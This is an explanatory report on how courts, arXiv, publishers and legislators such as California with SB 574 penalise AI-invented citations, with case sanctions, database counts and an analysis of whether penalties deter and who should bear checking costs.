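Suppose a patient sues over muscle damage from simvastatin, and her lawyer files a brief that cites 20 cases. The brief stays in the court's file under the lawyer's name, so nobody has to save a screenshot or ask a chatbot the same question 20 times to check the citations. The drug company's lawyers have to answer the brief and want to discredit it, so they will probably look up the cases. At five minutes per case, this would take them 100 minutes.

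A court can act on a false citation without finding out how it arose. In *State v. Smith*, decided on 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two invented cases in a criminal appeal brief. The lawyer admitted that she had not checked them properly but denied using generative AI to write that part. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026), the court never determined where the cases came from. It struck the citations and the arguments that relied on them, and referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel, because lawyers must verify citations whether or not they use AI.

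### Sanctions in court

The main public count comes from Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material, usually false citations. It held 2,334 cases in late November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). The database omits false citations that no court noticed, and it includes a few cases in which nobody confirmed the use of AI.

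British counts are smaller and vary with the definition. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) had listed 100 suspected and confirmed cases by late October. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales this year. The Bureau looked only at published judgments, and its count included AI-written witness statements.

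Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the 1,492 American entries in Charlotin's database in October. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of them and lawyers for 587. The database did not identify the AI tool in 466 of the lawyers' cases, so a regulator would have had no provider to pursue in most of them, although the lawyers were answerable in all of them.

Vaquill also read the orders in some of the best-known cases:

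| Case | What the lawyers did | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca*, New York, June 2023 | Avoided learning the truth and misled the court | $5,000 penalty |
| *People v. Crabill*, Colorado, November 2023 | Noticed the problem, did not alert the court, and blamed an intern | Suspension for a year and a day, of which he served 90 days |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, Oregon, December 2025 and March 2026 | Deleted the fake cases but kept the legal claims they were meant to support | $110,204 |
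| *Fletcher v. Experian*, Fifth Circuit, February 2026 | Was not forthcoming when the court asked | $2,500 |
| *Lnu v. Blanche*, Ninth Circuit, June 2026 | Filed a correction without disclosing the use of AI | $2,500 each and six months' suspension from that court |

The Oregon figure is the largest for an American lawyer in the database. The median among the 158 lawyers' cases with a dollar amount is $3,000. These amounts include both fines and the other side's legal fees, which can be much larger than a fine. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes an Alabama case in which a lawyer had to pay more than $55,000 in fees, and the court recommended that the state bar find the lawyer incompetent to practise. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a lighter penalty, in which a lawyer paid $1,000 and had to take a three-hour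 course, though the judge still granted part of his motion.

Several courts said that candour would have reduced the penalty. This is sensible, because the person who filed a false citation can usually correct it fastest. But the correction has to fix the argument as well as the citation. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware case, opponents pointed out that a brief contained invented quotations from real decisions. The lawyer removed the quotation marks and refiled the brief with the same inaccurate account of the decisions (Brinsa, 2026, *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*). The lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 himself and did not penalise the firm.

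Judges therefore apply the support test as well as the existence test. They can do so because reading cases is their job and the opposing party points them to the relevant page. They don't need the faithfulness test, because only what the decision says matters to the argument.

### California's SB 574

California wrote this duty into statute when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 574 on 30 September 2026. The law should take effect on 1 January 2027, the usual date for bills signed this year. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026) explains that a "steady stream" of cases involving careless lawyers and judges prompted the bill, which passed the state Senate 39–0.

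The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026) reproduces, requires lawyers who use generative AI to take reasonable steps to verify its output, including every case and statute it cites, and to correct errors. It also prohibits court papers from containing any citation that a lawyer responsible for the paper has not "personally verified", whether or not AI supplied the citation. Lawyers must tell the court when they used generative AI on a document.

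A lawyer's duty to verify citations is easier to enforce than an AI provider's duty to prevent false ones, because a lawyer who claims to have personally verified a case that doesn't exist has almost no defense. A provider whose system invents a case can argue that the error occurred despite reasonable precautions.

The duty is less clear when the case is real. The law does not define "verified", so a lawyer might argue that finding the case in a database was enough. An earlier version required lawyers to have "personally read and verified" each citation, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, but the final law omits "read". A court could still rely on the first duty, since a false account of a real case is an inaccurate output. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions another state's new court rule, which requires filers to verify that authorities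 "exist and are accurately cited". That wording also leaves some doubt about whether the authority must support the argument.

California gives lawyers 21 days to withdraw or correct a challenged filing before the court can impose sanctions under the amended procedure. This encourages quick corrections, but it also lets a careless lawyer file without checking citations and rely on the opponent to find the errors. The 21-day window does not expressly limit discipline by the State Bar, which could be the stronger threat to a lawyer who does this repeatedly.

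Courts can't fine a client for a lawyer's unverified citations, but they must normally hold the lawyer's firm jointly responsible. A firm like the one in *Leiske* would therefore have more reason to check its lawyers' work as well as train them. People without a lawyer seem to fall outside the personal verification rule, because it refers only to attorneys. But by signing, they still certify that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports their claims.

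### Penalties in science

Scientific papers also have named authors and a fixed text, but no opponent checks their references. Reviewers, who are usually unpaid, read mainly for methods and results and gain nothing by looking up a reference far down the list. Zhao and colleagues followed fabricated references from preprints into journals and found that most of them remained in the published versions.

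arXiv, the largest preprint server in physics and computer science, announced a specific penalty in May 2026. Its code of conduct makes every author fully responsible for a paper's contents, however the authors produced them. If a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check a language model's output, they lose the right to submit for a year, as FlowingData (2026) reports. After that, a reputable peer-reviewed venue has to accept their papers before arXiv will take them. 404 Media lists the examples given by Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section. They include hallucinated references and leftover remarks from the chatbot, such as an offer to make further changes.

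The high standard of proof protects authors whose real references contain small mistakes or are missing from databases.

Some academics welcomed the ban but called it unenforceable, according to the Times Higher Education headline *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*. The ban is unenforceable if enforcement means checking every paper. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, which generated almost 9,000 support tickets. The papers in Zhao and colleagues' study averaged about 44 references each. If September's papers had as many, and the fabrication rate of August 2025 still held, they contained about 7,000 fabricated references among 1.8 million. Software that caught 95% of these and wrongly flagged 2% of real references would produce about 42,000 flags, only 16% of them correct.

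arXiv could deter people from submitting invented references without checking every paper. Suppose it examined a random 2% of papers, about 800 a month. Someone who submitted one paper with an invented reference would run a 2% risk of a ban. Someone who submitted ten such papers in a year would run an 18% risk, so the deterrent would be strongest for people who produce many unchecked papers.

The ban could also severely punish people who did little wrong. A co-author who contributed only the statistics is as responsible as the person who pasted in the references. Zhao and colleagues found that fabricated references were especially common among small teams of early-career researchers, for whom losing a year may be more damaging than for an established professor. A shorter ban for a first offence, or for authors who report the error themselves, would follow the courts' practice of rewarding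 candour.

Conferences can reject the paper before publication, as ICLR did in 2026. The authors then lose their place at that meeting but can still submit elsewhere. Conferences can also easily miss fabricated references, as NeurIPS did in papers it accepted in 2025. Journals can reject a paper too, and after publication they can correct or retract it. Correction suits a reference that lists the wrong authors for a real article, but retraction makes more sense when an invented study supports the paper's main claim, because removing the reference would leave the claim without evidence.

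### Consultancies and government

Consultants' reports have named publishers too, but nobody has to read them critically. Hale's *A major KPMG report on AI* (June 2026) described a report by the accounting and consulting firm as full of AI hallucinations. GPTZero, whose software had also found the NeurIPS fabrications, warned that false citations were becoming more common. No judge has the authority over such a report that a judge has over a brief. A client who paid for one could demand a refund if the contract allowed it. When a firm publishes a report to display its expertise, the main consequence of false citations is embarrassment, and that depends on an outsider checking them.

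Government lawyers face firmer consequences because they appear before courts. In a High Court dispute, a senior prosecutor for the Crown Prosecution Service in England and Wales cited a nonexistent case. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report that two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". The Guardian understood that the case came from an AI response to an internet search.

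The UK's attribution rule might not have helped here even if it had been in force and the prosecutor had used Google's search engine, because the rule is hard to apply to a source that does not exist. Her duty to the court applied whichever product she used.

### Whether sanctions deter

The early sanctions did not prevent a surge in American cases involving lawyers. Vaquill counted 4 in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 by 12 October. Pfefferkorn, in *Who’s Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, notes that the problem has persisted despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses. But lawyers' use of AI was probably growing too, so the count could have risen even if each user had become more careful.

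The number of new cases may now be falling. Robert reports that Charlotin recorded 462 cases worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, a drop from about five a day to four. The fourth quarter's 117 cases so far are not yet comparable, because the quarter is incomplete and some decisions reach the database late. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, more than the fourth-quarter total, which suggests that some of the additions were older decisions. Courts also rule weeks or months after a filing, so even a complete count would reflect how people behaved earlier in the year.

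Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools. That is plausible for products that search legal databases, though GPT-5.1 invented more cases than an early GPT-4o in the legal drafting test by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson. Fear of sanctions may also have contributed. A lawyer who wants to avoid a fine will first check whether each case exists, since opponents can catch invented cases most easily. Invented cases would then become rarer while false accounts of real ones remained, a shift the count would not show. This fits the Fifth Circuit's observation, cited in Calvert's *A Ceaseless Struggle* (2026), that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes or statements of law".

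Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves would be a better test, because lawyers have more to lose. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) found that New York's state courts were not imposing large fines on non-lawyers. If sanctions worked, the number of cases involving lawyers should grow more slowly. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson show cases growing steadily in both groups, with no sign of such a difference. But their totals don't account for how many people in each group used AI.

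Typical fines are probably too small to deter a lawyer who thinks only about money. Suppose a lawyer saves $600 of working time by not checking a brief, one unchecked brief in ten contains an invented case, and courts penalise half of those. Then 5% of unchecked briefs lead to a penalty, and by the same formula as for providers, the penalty would have to exceed $12,000 to deter the lawyer, four times the median. Suspension and lost clients add considerably to what a lawyer stands to lose. About a fifth of the cases in the database involving American lawyers led to a professional sanction, and Charlotin told AFP that even lawyers who go on to win have their credibility "in tatters".

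The main studies of fabricated references cover papers from before May 2026, which is too early to test arXiv's ban. Submissions have kept rising, to 42,000 in October according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), but that count doesn't show how many references were fabricated. Researchers could compare arXiv with a server that has no such ban, such as bioRxiv. If the share of fabricated references fell from 0.39% to 0.20% on arXiv but stayed at 0.21% on bioRxiv, the ban would be a likely cause, whereas if it fell by half on both, better models would be a more likely cause.

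### Who should bear the cost of checking

Critics can object that these duties penalize users for a product's faults, as when a court fines a lawyer who trusted a commercial research tool that invented cases. In a Sixth Circuit case, *United States v. Farris*, the lawyer had used CoCounsel, an AI tool from Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal research service Westlaw. Vaquill reports that the court warned that even tools from trusted suppliers can still make errors.

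Defenders of the duty reply that the user is best placed to check a citation. The lawyer knows what it is meant to prove, has to understand the case to argue from it, and decides whether to file. No provider can know how a lawyer will use an answer copied into a brief. Without the duty, the burden would fall on opponents and judges, who had even less to do with the error. In *LeTennier*, a New York appeal court pointed out that they may spend "countless hours" separating fact from fiction, as NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* recounts.

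The reply is persuasive about checking whether a case supports the argument, but much weaker about checking whether the case exists. A provider can set up an automatic check against a case database once, for all its customers. If 10,000 lawyers each spend 20 minutes a week confirming that cases exist, together they spend more than 3,000 hours a week on a task that software could mostly do. Lawyers should be reading each case anyway to see whether it supports their argument. It therefore makes sense to hold providers responsible for invented cases and lawyers responsible for what they file, without letting either use the other's duty as an excuse.

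The reply also works badly for people without lawyers, who account for 59% of the American cases. One New York litigant told a court that he lacked access to specialised legal resources. People in this position can often check online whether a case exists, but may not understand it well enough to tell whether it helps them. AI may also be the only legal assistance they can afford, so heavy fines could deter some of them from using a tool that would have helped. Courts could automatically check whether the cited cases exist when a document arrives, and return it with the doubtful citations marked. Liu and her co-authors have proposed automatic checking to reduce the burden on courts. The false alarms would do less harm if a flag led only to a request for a copy of the case.

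These duties do not apply to ordinary readers of chatbot answers. A patient who asks about grapefruit juice files nothing, signs nothing and has no opponent looking for mistakes. Her health is a reason to check the hospital's leaflet, but she may never open it if the answer sounds right. If the answer is wrong and she repeats it to a friend, no court or publisher will correct her, and neither the hospital nor the chatbot's provider will learn of it.
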